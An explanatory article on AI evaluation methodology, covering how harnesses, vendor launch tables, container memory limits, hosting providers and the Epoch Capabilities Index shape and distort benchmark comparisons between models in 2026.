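Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, ran five open models three times in each of their five harnesses on 107 medical tasks. The tasks included calculating risk scores, finding facts in long patient histories and resolving insurance denials. Because every combination had the same number of runs, they could divide the variation exactly into parts due to the model, the harness, the interaction between them, and differences between repeated runs.

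The harness and the interaction together accounted for about a quarter of the variation. No harness was best for all models and tasks. Gemma4-26B, for example, answered 49% of the questions about patient histories correctly in ZeroClaw and 77% in Codex. Harnesses usually differed more in how often they produced an answer than in how accurate the answers were. A low score may therefore mean that the harness stopped before the model answered, even if the model could have found the right answer.

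### METR's harnesses and commercial products

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task an agent completes about half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person takes to do it. METR usually runs models in its own general-purpose harnesses, so critics have asked whether Claude Code or Codex would produce much better results.

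METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares harnesses by running Claude Opus 4.5 in both ReAct and Claude Code, and GPT-5 in both Triframe and Codex. Triframe is more elaborate than ReAct. Before each step, it has one copy of the model give advice, several others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals.

METR recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of them, which is close to chance. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Triframe was probably a little better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Raising the token budget for Opus in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million hardly changed the result.

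This is decent evidence that METR's published time horizons for these models aren't low merely because it avoided commercial harnesses. The commercial products may still be better for their customers, because developers designed them for work with a person who checks in and answers questions, and METR's tests have no such person. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering to do more work, though there was no user to respond. METR also tested ordinary GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which might work better in the Codex harness.

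### Why some studies credit the model and others the harness

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of models, which also affected Bulut's figure of 81% for the model. Suppose two current models score 60% and 64% in a simple harness, and a better harness adds 10 points to each. A much older model is then added to the comparison, and it gains the same 10 points.

| Model | Simple harness | Better harness | Average |
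|---|---|---|---|
| Current model A | 60 | 70 | 65 |
| Current model B | 64 | 74 | 69 |
| Older model | 20 | 30 | 25 |

With only the current models, the variance between model averages is 4 and the variance between harness averages is 25. There is no interaction between model and harness, so the model accounts for 4/29 of the total variance, or 14%, and the harness for 86%. Adding the older model raises the variance between model averages to about 395 and leaves the variance between harness averages at 25. The model then accounts for 94% of the total and the harness for 6%, although the harness still adds exactly 10 points to every model's score.

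The same thing happens with real scores. The shares below come from applying Wang and colleagues' method to the average scores that Yao and colleagues published. Each combination ran only once, so the last column includes random variation as well as interaction.

| Models included | Model | Harness | Interaction and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B | 31% | 28% | 41% |
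| The same eight and Gemma-4-31B | 71% | 11% | 17% |
| All ten | 51% | 11% | 38% |

Gemma scored about 10 points below the other eight models on average. Including it more than doubled the model's share of the variance, while the variance between harnesses rose only from 1.7 to 1.9. Adding Qwen then lowered the model's share because Qwen did so badly in two harnesses. A buyer could not work out from these percentages how many points a different harness might add.

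The choice of harnesses matters for the same reason. Liu and Han compared three mature, widely used coding harnesses and found few differences in scores. Gundlach and colleagues compared a general harness with ones made for particular benchmarks, where larger differences are likely. Poor installation can also lower a harness's score. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

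Two harnesses with similar pass rates can still differ greatly in performance at equal cost. Suppose both reach 50%, but one spends $1 per task and the other $20. There is no harness effect on accuracy alone. But if spending more usually raises accuracy, there is a large effect at equal cost, because the second harness needed 20 times the money for the same result. Gundlach and colleagues can therefore find that harnesses play a large role in price and performance together, even though Vats and Golev found similar pass rates.

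Studies also differ in how they treat the interaction between model and harness. Wang and colleagues include it in the harness's share to get their figure of a quarter, since swapping the harness changes it, but swapping the model changes it just as much. Measuring the average spread between harnesses for each model, and then between models for each harness, includes the interaction in both figures. Reporting the interaction separately is clearer, with repeated runs to distinguish it from noise.

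Because of these differences, an estimate from one study rarely applies to another. For most current models in well-made harnesses, the evidence suggests that changing the harness typically shifts accuracy by a few points, but the shift is much larger for some combinations of model and harness. Effects on cost are less predictable and often larger.

### One shared harness or the best one for each model

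A simple shared harness shows which model does better under the same stated conditions. Testing each model in several harnesses and reporting its best score gives a better idea of what the model can achieve. Four of the models from *Harness-Bench* show how much this choice can matter:

| Model | Everyone in Claude Code | Everyone in OpenCode | Best of seven harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.6 | 71.0 | 73.1 |
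| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69.5 | 66.9 | 69.5 |
| Kimi-K3 | 60.0 | 69.5 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 61.7 | 65.1 | 65.1 |

GPT-5.6 Luna scores 9.5 points higher than Kimi-K3 in Claude Code and 2.6 points lower in OpenCode. They tie when each runs in its best harness. All three comparisons are valid, but the Claude Code ranking would mislead someone who wants to use Kimi-K3 in OpenCode.

A shared harness is cheaper to run, and evaluators can't favour a model by spending more time on its setup. However, even a very simple harness may suit some models better than others.

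Choosing the best harness for each model can exaggerate the model's score. Suppose three harnesses are equally good and an evaluator runs each once on Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks. With the random variation Liu and Han found, the highest score would be about 3 points above the average by luck alone.

Yao and colleagues avoided this by choosing harnesses on one set of tasks and testing them on another, as the NAAIMES guidance advises. Giving each model its own harness instead of a shared one changed the average score on new tasks, which includes partial credit, by no more than 0.14 points, but it raised the share of tasks completed in full by 2.5 to 2.7 points. A well-chosen shared harness may therefore lose little when the aim is to compare average scores.

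In tests of dangerous abilities, even a small average loss may matter, because one model could be far more capable in a harness that nobody tried. Gundlach and colleagues recommend running several harnesses and taking the best result to find a system's maximum ability. Each model should also get a similar amount of harness tuning, because otherwise some of the difference between models may reflect the engineers' time. Starace notes that in its original time-horizon study, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two models and did less for the others.

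## One benchmark name, different numbers: the model launches of September 2026

An evaluator has to run every model to compare them in one shared harness or in the best harness for each. But the table a company publishes when it launches a model usually combines its own test results for the new model with scores that others published for rival models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all launched models in the first days of September 2026, and all four reported results on DeepSWE v1.1, a set of 113 long programming tasks.

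Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 67.4%, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.7%, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 75.4% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 74.1%. Marie (2026) points out in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that someone who saw only these figures might conclude that Meta had the best model for agentic coding and that Anthropic was far behind. Each task is worth about 0.9 points, so the top three models are within about two tasks of one another, and Fable 5.1 is seven to nine tasks behind them.

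### Where the DeepSWE scores came from

Each company reported a new result for its own model, but most of the scores for rivals were copied from other sources. According to Marie, Google and Meta state in their method notes that they took competitors' DeepSWE scores from the benchmark's public leaderboard. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives no source for rivals' DeepSWE scores, but the 67.4% it lists for Fable 5.1 matches the figure in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

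| Model | Own score | Source of rivals' DeepSWE scores | Settings given with the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 67.4% | Developers' own reports or leaderboards | Maximum reasoning effort, default sampling, average of five trials |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.7% | Public leaderboard | Left to a separate method note |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 75.4% | Public leaderboard | Maximum reasoning effort |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | Not stated | Best result at any reasoning effort |

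Marie found a clearer sign of copying in OpenAI's row for Terminal-Bench 4.0, which at launch repeated four of Anthropic's numbers exactly. OpenAI has apparently since revised the row, which now lists the older Claude Fable 5 at 44.5%, the public leaderboard's figure, instead of Anthropic's 42.0%.

Marie does not object to copying itself, since quoting a public result can be fairer than running a rival's model in an unfamiliar setup. The problem is that a company may give its new model the newest harness and the highest effort setting but list older results from weaker setups for its rivals. Meta had a rule against this for an earlier model. Its *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* says Meta reported the better of a rival's own score and Meta's attempt to reproduce it, though it relied mainly on rivals' own scores for coding and agent benchmarks.

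The DeepSWE settings the companies disclosed differ. Anthropic used maximum effort, while OpenAI took the best result from any effort level. More effort usually helps, but on FrontierCode, another coding benchmark, Fable 5.1 did best at medium effort. Taking the highest of several noisy scores also lets luck raise the result somewhat. Neither Anthropic's system card nor the launch pages from Meta and OpenAI name the harness used for DeepSWE. Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4, but It Is Still Missing* (2026) reports that Meta's result was still absent from the public leaderboard on September 4, two days after the launch.

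Anthropic partly blames the tests for Fable 5.1's low score. DeepSWE's hidden tests often fit a single reference solution, and Anthropic found that some of the model's repairs failed because they were more thorough than the task required, for example by checking inputs and raising errors. It doesn't say how many tasks this affected. The explanation is plausible, since two older Claude models scored higher on DeepSWE but lower on most other benchmarks in the system card. But it also favors Anthropic, and outsiders would need to read the failed attempts to check it.

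### Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0

The four companies' tables conflict most clearly on Claude Opus 5, an earlier Anthropic model that all four include for comparison. On OSWorld 2.0, a set of 108 long tasks that a model carries out on a computer desktop with mouse and keyboard, Opus 5 scores 75.4% in two of the tables and 68.3% in another.

These are partial scores, which give credit for each checkpoint a model reaches. A strict score counts only the tasks on which the model reaches every checkpoint. The leaderboard site Steel records who ran each test and how, which helps trace the numbers. One evaluator, the company Snorkel AI, helped create the benchmark.

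| Where Opus 5's score appears | Partial | Strict | What is known about the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, earlier result | 70.6% | – | Average of five runs, up to 500 steps |
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 system card | 75.4% | 39.6% | August version of the tasks, with later fixes |
| Google | 75.4% | – | Copied from Anthropic |
| Meta | 68.3% | 31.4% | Matches a run by Snorkel AI |
| OpenAI | 70.2% | – | Only tasks that work offline, run by the benchmark's authors |

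Anthropic attributes the rise from its earlier result to using the benchmark's August tasks and later corrections, along with additional fixes to the setup and grading that it had reported to the benchmark's developers. It warns that the new scores are not directly comparable with results from earlier releases. OpenAI says in a footnote that its table does not use Anthropic's "modified tasks and modified grading". OpenAI's own figures come from a subset of the benchmark, so GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% and Fable 5.1's 77.9% are not results on the same test.

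Which model ranks first depends on which Opus 5 score is used. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* gives Muse Spark a strict score of 32.0%, slightly ahead of Opus 5 at 31.4%. Using Anthropic's score of 39.6% for Opus 5 would put Muse Spark 7.6 points behind.

Snorkel AI's leaderboard lists Opus 5 at maximum effort twice, with partial scores of 77.7% and 68.3%. Both rows specify batched tool calls, which let a model send several actions at once. Naming the model, effort and tool setting is therefore not enough to identify a score.

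The step limit can matter even more. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) gives the older Claude Opus 4.7 a partial score of 20.3% with 150 steps, while Steel lists it at 49.1% with 500. GPT-5.5, which used batched tool calls, rose only from 46.7% to 49.5%. The gap between the two models was 26.4 points at 150 steps and 0.4 points at 500.

### Opus 5 on AutomationBench

The scores differ more on AutomationBench, which tests whether an agent can carry out business tasks, such as updating customer records, across a simulated company's apps.

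| Model | Anthropic's table | OpenAI's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 18.1% | 46.7% |
| The company's new model | 31.4% | 41.4% | 49.6% |

Anthropic took its Claude figures from the benchmark's leaderboard, which uses a private set of tasks. Meta's launch page shows the effort level but not the task set, harness or grading. Marie suggests that the benchmark version, harness, tools, budgets or scoring may differ, but Meta's page doesn't give enough detail to tell which of these explains the different numbers.

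Models that appear in more than one table still help readers interpret the scores. Opus 5 scores 23 points higher in Meta's table than in OpenAI's, and GPT-5.6 Sol nearly 29 points higher, so Muse Spark's 49.6% in Meta's table can't be compared directly with GPT-6 Astra's 41.4% in OpenAI's. Muse Spark is slightly behind Opus 5 in Meta's table, while Astra is well ahead of Opus 5 in OpenAI's. This suggests that Astra is the stronger model on AutomationBench, though only a test of both under the same conditions could confirm it.

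### Prompts, graders and safeguards

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they used different prompts for FrontierCode. The difference matters because the benchmark fails a solution for even a useful change to a file outside the task's scope. At high effort, Fable 5.1 sometimes made small unrequested edits, such as adding a comment in a neighbouring file. Anthropic found that an instruction to be brief reduced these edits, but it reported the score without that instruction. OpenAI gave Astra extra instructions, which included avoiding "unrelated cleanup and unnecessary complexity". It says they resemble part of the prompt in its Codex product and that it did not optimise them for the test.

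Astra scored 64.5% and Fable 5.1 scored 63.6%, but the two models received different instructions. OpenAI's choice of instructions is closer to how customers use its model, while Anthropic's is closer to the official test. Both choices are defensible, but the 0.9-point gap is too small to rank the models given that difference.

OpenAI ran its own tests of rival models on HealthBench Professional, a set of conversations about clinical work that a language model grades. Fable 5.1 scored 58.1% in OpenAI's test and 62.1% in Anthropic's. OpenAI's scores for two other Claude models were also lower than Anthropic's, by 2.4 and 3.4 points. OpenAI used its own GPT-5.4 as the grader and Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8, but neither company tested how much of the difference came from the grader. Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 5.3 points with OpenAI's score for Fable 5.1 and by 1.3 points with Anthropic's.

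Safeguards can also change a score without changing the weights. Anthropic sells Fable 5.1 with filters that block risky requests in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1, which it offers only to vetted users, has the same weights and looser filters. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, a difference about twice its standard error.

In some tests, an older Claude model takes over when a filter blocks Fable 5.1, so the published score includes a little of the older model's work. In one set of programming tests, this happened at least once in 72% of runs, though it affected fewer than 1% of turns. On OSWorld 2.0, Fable 5.1 instead received a zero for any task where a filter blocked it.

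### How a memory limit ends an attempt

Launch tables rarely describe the computers on which an agent worked. In Anthropic's experiment with resource limits on Terminal-Bench 2.0, scores varied by 6 points. Anthropic began the experiment because its results did not match the public leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

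A container has one memory setting for the amount the machine reserves in advance and another for a hard limit. If the agent's programs exceed the hard limit, the system kills the container. Suppose a task recommends 4 gigabytes and the evaluator uses that number for both settings. If the agent runs tests that need 3.5 gigabytes most of the time but briefly need 4.2, the system kills the container, and the attempt fails even if the agent's repair was correct. With a hard limit of 12 gigabytes, the agent could have finished.

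Anthropic had made the two settings equal. The public leaderboard used a different hosting service, which let containers briefly exceed their allocation. Both evaluators followed the same published recommendations, but their agents worked under different conditions.

Infrastructure errors ended 5.8% of attempts under strict resource limits, 2.1% at three times the recommended resources, and 0.5% with no cap. Scores rose clearly only beyond three times the recommended resources. From that level to no cap, errors fell by 1.6 points while the success rate rose by almost 4 points, so more than half of that rise must have come from attempts that would otherwise have failed without crashing.

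Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both memory settings, with enough room between them for brief peaks in memory use. Until evaluators document and match their setups, it advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points on agent benchmarks. By that standard, the order of the top three models on DeepSWE is uncertain, and so is the lead of GPT-6 Astra (57.9%) over Fable 5.1 (55.8%) on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The threshold is a rough guide, because it comes from an older version of Terminal-Bench. Version 4.0 has longer time limits and gives some tasks more memory, and Anthropic expects the machines to affect its scores less.

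Anthropic has also noticed that success rates vary with the time of day. It suspects that busy servers respond more slowly, which would leave agents less time to work, but it has not measured the effect.

### The same weights from different hosts

Many evaluators pay a hosting company to run open models for them. Epoch AI tested how much the choice of host affects scores by running five open models through several companies. It used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, and kept everything else the same. It averaged four runs, retried each failed request up to three times, and counted any remaining errors as wrong answers.

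Scores differed between hosts for every model, by amounts that varied from model to model. There were several causes:

- Some hosts refused requests because too many had arrived in a short time. This particularly affected GLM-4.6, a newer model that hosts generally served worse than established ones such as Qwen3.
- Some returned empty or unfinished answers before reaching the token limit.
- Others had a lower token limit than they advertised. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B needs more than 32,000 tokens to answer some GPQA questions properly, and Epoch AI had to drop hosts that did not allow that many.
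- Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's hosting service, was the host mentioned in the first section that did not receive the reasoning setting. Epoch AI's requests reached it through a forwarding company.

The experiment shows what an evaluator would get by accepting the results as they came. Epoch AI nearly always repeats failed requests until no errors remain for its published scores, so the differences in those scores should be smaller. But an unfinished answer does not always produce an error message, and an ignored reasoning setting never does. An evaluator might notice either problem only by reading the answers or comparing them with another host's.

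Even a single host can offer more than one interface to a model. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported a 23-percentage-point difference on tau-bench, a customer-service test, between its own interface and the standard one that many companies support. That gap is larger than most of the harness effects in the previous section. OpenAI reported gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface. Both companies benefit if customers use their preferred interfaces, so independent measurements would be useful. Still, the standard interface may lack features that a model needs, as Anthropic's version does.

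### Why question tests agree better than agent tests

Despite these problems, developers' own scores on GPQA mostly match independent ones. Epoch AI compared its results with the published scores of eight leading models from 2023 to 2025, one from each developer. For each model it calculated

z = (published score − Epoch AI's score) / standard error of Epoch AI's score.

For GPT-5, this was (85.7 − 84.5) / 2.2, or about 0.5. A value above about 2 or below about −2 would suggest a real difference, and all eight were between −1 and 1. The largest gaps were for Llama 4 Maverick, whose published score was 2.8 points higher than Epoch AI's, and Mistral Large, whose published score was 2.7 points lower.

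This is good evidence against large exaggerations but not small ones. The standard errors were between 2 and 3.2 points, so an inflated score would usually have to be 4 to 6 points too high to be detected. Epoch AI separately ran gpt-oss with different prompts and temperatures, and the model's average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, that range was no larger than the variation between repeated runs of the same setup.

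A multiple-choice test has few parts that can differ. The model gets a question with four options, writes an answer and chooses a letter, and a simple program checks the letter. An agent test also needs tools, a machine, rules for shortening the history, and limits on steps and time. The grader may have to inspect a whole project or desktop.

Small faults also have more chances to ruin a long task. If each call to a model or tool fails with probability f and nothing retries it, the chance of at least one failure in n calls is

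1 − (1 − f)^n.

If one call in a thousand fails, a question that takes one call has a 0.1% chance of being affected. OSWorld 2.0 tasks average about 318 tool calls, which gives a 27% chance of at least one failure. Agents can recover from many faults, so the effect on the score will usually be smaller, but two evaluators with slightly different error rates could still get noticeably different results.

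Agent scores can agree when evaluators use similar setups. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic ran its models in Claude Code, the same harness the public leaderboard used for them. Opus 5 scored 52.3% in Anthropic's test and 51.8% on the leaderboard, and Fable 5 scored 42.0% and 44.5%. Anthropic considers both differences within the noise. A gap as large as the 23-point one for Opus 5 on AutomationBench is therefore not inevitable in agent tests.

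Agreement between GPQA scores is also becoming less useful, because the six models in OpenAI's September table all scored between 92.6% and 96.0%, a difference of about seven questions.

### What to find out before comparing two scores

In *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the testing company Vals AI lists the host, sampling settings, effort level and output limit of 128,000 tokens beside its results, which shows that an evaluator can publish many of the relevant settings in little space. A reader comparing two agent scores needs those details and several others. The examples below come from Anthropic's system card unless the table names another source.

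| What to check | Example |
|---|---|
| Benchmark version and tasks included | OpenAI ran 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks for two of its models because of infrastructure problems, according to Epoch AI. |
| Exact model and safeguards | On Toolathlon, a test of tool use, safeguards ended 4 of Fable 5.1's 324 attempts, which counted as failures. |
| Reasoning effort | Fable 5.1's FrontierCode score is from medium effort and Fable 5's from the second-highest setting. |
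| Harness, prompt and tools | The public harness for the Legal Agent Benchmark offers six tools, and Anthropic's version offers two. |
| Limits on steps, tokens and time | Anthropic ran ProgramBench, which asks agents to rebuild existing software, without the usual six-hour limit. |
| Memory and processors, including hard limits | Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives a few tasks more of both than earlier versions did. |
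| Host and interface | OpenAI warns that its test results may differ slightly from those in ChatGPT, in a note on its launch page. |
| Number of runs and how the evaluator combined them | Google's later Gemini 4 Argon has an OSWorld 2.0 score from the best of three runs, according to Steel, while Anthropic averages five. |
| Grader | On DRACO, a test of research reports, changing the judging model can move scores by 10 to 25 points while leaving the order the same. |
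| Treatment of failed runs | Toolathlon's public leaderboard counts runs that produced no output as failures, which lowered two Claude models' scores by about 3 points. |
| Who ran each test | Two scores in the same table may come from different evaluators, as in Meta's DeepSWE row. |

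## Combining many benchmarks into one number: the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single number that Epoch AI calculates for a model from its scores on several benchmarks. It allows comparisons between models that nobody has run on the same test, and it covers longer periods than any one benchmark can, because most benchmarks become too easy within a few years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, with funding from Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

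### From scores to a common scale

The method resembles Bulut's analysis of SWE-bench Verified, but it uses a model's average score on each benchmark instead of its results on individual tasks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the equation as

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

C is the model's capability, which Epoch AI publishes as its ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and a model with C equal to D should score 50%. The slope α sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model has to gain about 35 points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

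A small invented example shows how one shared model can connect two tests:

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | – |
| Q | 73% | 27% |
| R | – | 50% |

Rearranging the equation gives C − D = ln(score / (1 − score)) / α. Suppose both slopes are 0.1 and we set Q's capability at 150. Q's 73% on the easy test has log-odds of about 1, so Q is 10 points above that test's difficulty, which must be 140. Q's 27% on the hard test has log-odds of about −1, so that test's difficulty is 160. P and R each scored 50%, so their capabilities equal the difficulties of the tests they took, 140 and 160. R is therefore 20 points above P, even though they got the same score and had no test in common. The equation also predicts that P would score about 12% on the hard test.

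The comparison between P and R depends entirely on Q. If the people who ran the hard test had given Q a better harness, and Q had scored 50% instead of 27%, the estimates of the hard test's difficulty and R's capability would both drop to 150, even though R's result had not changed.

The real index is less fragile because many models connect the benchmarks. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, since scores near 0% or 100% are poor measures of capability. It estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only the scores, not release dates or computing power. It then sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to these two.

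The estimates allow for noise, which differs between benchmarks. If μ is the expected score, the standard deviation of actual scores around it is

2σ × √(μ(1 − μ)),

where σ is the benchmark's own noise level. With σ at 0.1, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50% and 6 points at 90%. A noisy benchmark therefore has less influence on a model's ECI than a consistent one with the same slope.

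### Which runs enter the index

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports that 264 models have a published ECI. Epoch AI runs 13 benchmarks itself, including GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified. It takes results for 32 others, including DeepSWE, FrontierCode and OSWorld 2.0, from outside leaderboards. Scores for the remaining 14, mostly older tests such as MMLU and HellaSwag, come from developers' reports.

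Epoch AI uses consistent settings for the tests it runs, but Ho and colleagues note that outside sources generally don't use the same harness for every model on a benchmark. The equation has no harness term, so if a developer's harness raises a model's scores on several agent benchmarks, the model's capability estimate also goes up. Ho and colleagues left out the many agents that teams had built specially for SWE-bench Verified, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

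The index also combines different test-time budgets. For each benchmark, Epoch AI takes a model's highest score across reasoning-effort settings and hosting companies. Epoch AI lists GPT-5.2 at four effort levels, from low to extra high, and gives all four the same ECI, 153.7. A model's best mathematics score may come from one setting and its best coding score from another, so its ECI may not describe any configuration a customer can buy. Models tested at more settings also have more chances to get a high score by luck.

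The index also combines the effects of pretraining and post-training, because Epoch AI tests only chat and instruction-tuned versions of models, not base models. Anthropic runs its own version of Epoch AI's software with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

### The case for one number

Combining benchmarks makes sense only if models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, and Epoch AI found that they do. Across 17 benchmarks, the median rank correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for tests in different categories.

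Psychologists have long known that people's results on different mental tests also tend to be positively correlated. Charles Spearman called the common factor g. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, treated 39 models as test-takers and 14 benchmarks as tests, and found strong positive correlations among the benchmark results.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to the data behind an earlier version of the index. The first component accounted for about half the variance and gave positive weight to every benchmark. The shared factor can be stronger when models have been prepared equally, as Zhang and colleagues found with fine-tuning.

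Ho and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, which found that a handful of components explained much of the variation between public models. Within a model family, these components rose in proportion to the logarithm of training compute. Ho and colleagues found a similar relationship with their own index, which is calculated without using compute. In three Llama families, ten times as much compute went with a gain of about 0.3 to 0.5 units on the original scale, where GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about 1 unit apart. These figures are rough because each family contained only four models.

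The index also did well at predicting METR's time horizons, which were not in the original data. Ho and colleagues fitted a line to about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. The index accounted for 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks with enough data. Epoch AI has since added METR's time horizons to the index, so repeating this check today would be partly circular.

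### Models with the same total

In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 both had an ECI of 166, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The tie doesn't mean the two models are equally good at the same things.

Epoch AI's component analysis shows one way such models can differ. The second component had high positive weights on tests in which an agent works in a simulated office, uses a desktop computer or plays the factory-building game Factorio. It had negative weights on tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness".

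The two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among those five, and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o was among the five lowest. On the general index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and this version of GPT-4o scores 129.4. A buyer who looked only at these totals would consider the models equal, though they were good at different kinds of work.

The component was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI had to estimate missing scores from those of similar models before calculating it. Harnesses may also have contributed, because the benchmarks with the largest positive weights all test agents. But Ho and colleagues saw a similar pattern without estimating any missing scores. Claude models scored higher than their overall scores predicted on SWE-bench Verified and lower on GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

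It is also unclear how many factors there are. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one 2023 study found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), and another from the same year found only one. The number depends partly on how varied the tests and models are.

A strong general factor has two possible explanations, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". On the deep view, models have one underlying ability, and improving it makes them better at everything. On the contingent view, there are many separate abilities, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either case. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent view, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

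The difference matters to anyone using the index to predict performance on a new kind of task. A model with a high ECI should do well on a task that no developer has prepared for if the deep view is right, but it may do badly if the contingent view is right. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual, but outsiders don't know what is unusual for a model because they haven't seen its training data.

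### A scale with no natural unit

Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does adding 10 to every capability and difficulty. The scale's unit and zero point are therefore arbitrary, like those of Celsius and Fahrenheit, and Epoch AI sets them by fixing two models at 130 and 150.

It is harder to tell whether equal distances on the scale represent equal gains in capability. Epoch AI says that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, and that a change in the index's rate of growth indicates faster or slower progress. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *General capability* objects that answering questions about acceleration requires a scale that is linear in capability. A scale may put models in roughly the right order even if a one-point rise represents a larger gain in some parts of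 the scale than in others.

In the invented example, suppose developers released P, Q and R a year apart. With both slopes at 0.1, their capabilities are 140, 150 and 160, so progress is steady. If the hard test's slope is 0.05 instead, its difficulty and R's capability both become 170. Progress then seems to have doubled, from 10 points in the first year to 20 in the second, even though the scores are the same. One shared model is not enough to tell which slope is right.

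With more shared models, the data constrain the slopes, but only if the assumed curve is correct. Ho and colleagues also tried replacing the S-shaped curve with a straight line that has a floor at 0% and a ceiling at 100%. The straight line explained 86.8% of the variance in scores and the S-shaped curve explained 86.4%, so the data gave little reason to prefer either.

Epoch AI reports that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that growth had accelerated by 90% in April 2024. METR's time horizons also showed an acceleration, but of 40% and in October of that year.

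The choice of tests could account for part of the acceleration. Reasoning models brought large gains in mathematics and coding, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. An index with more tests of other work, such as editing or translation, might have shown a smaller change. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would also give it about twice the weight in the index, even with the same questions.

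Ho and colleagues checked for this by repeatedly dropping a random selection of benchmarks. The median growth rate was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as the original 0.55, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. This shows that no small group of tests determines the overall rate. It is weaker evidence that the mix of subjects doesn't affect the rate, because dropping benchmarks at random from a list that leans towards mathematics usually leaves a list that leans the same way. In simulations with no acceleration, their detection method still reported acceleration 38% of the time on average.

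### Three months behind or six to seven

Developers and governments often want to know how far open models trail the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this gap on a different general index, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. The closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) had compared models on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. The best open model there was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, and closed models had reached its level six to seven months earlier.

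Stating the gap between open and closed models in months avoids the problem of units. The calculation depends only on when a closed model first matched the open model's score, and stretching part of the scale doesn't change that date. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of 8 ECI points, or four months, since January. Stretching the scale would change the 8 points but not the four months.

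Both methods depend on the tests used, which were different here. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the general ECI contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI added 34 and refitted the equation to produce the Cyber ECI. An early version used about fifteen benchmarks that Epoch AI says mostly measured how well a model could build working exploits for software flaws. An open model could be far behind at building exploits and still have a high general score.

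The two figures also describe different models at different times. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, after Barry's comparison. Raschka's lag was 64 days on that date and grew to 93 by December 3 because no better open model had come out. Raschka counted only publicly available closed models, while the Cyber ECI also covers an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that has no general ECI. The three-month figure therefore doesn't contradict the six-to-seven-month one, and averaging them would not give a better estimate.

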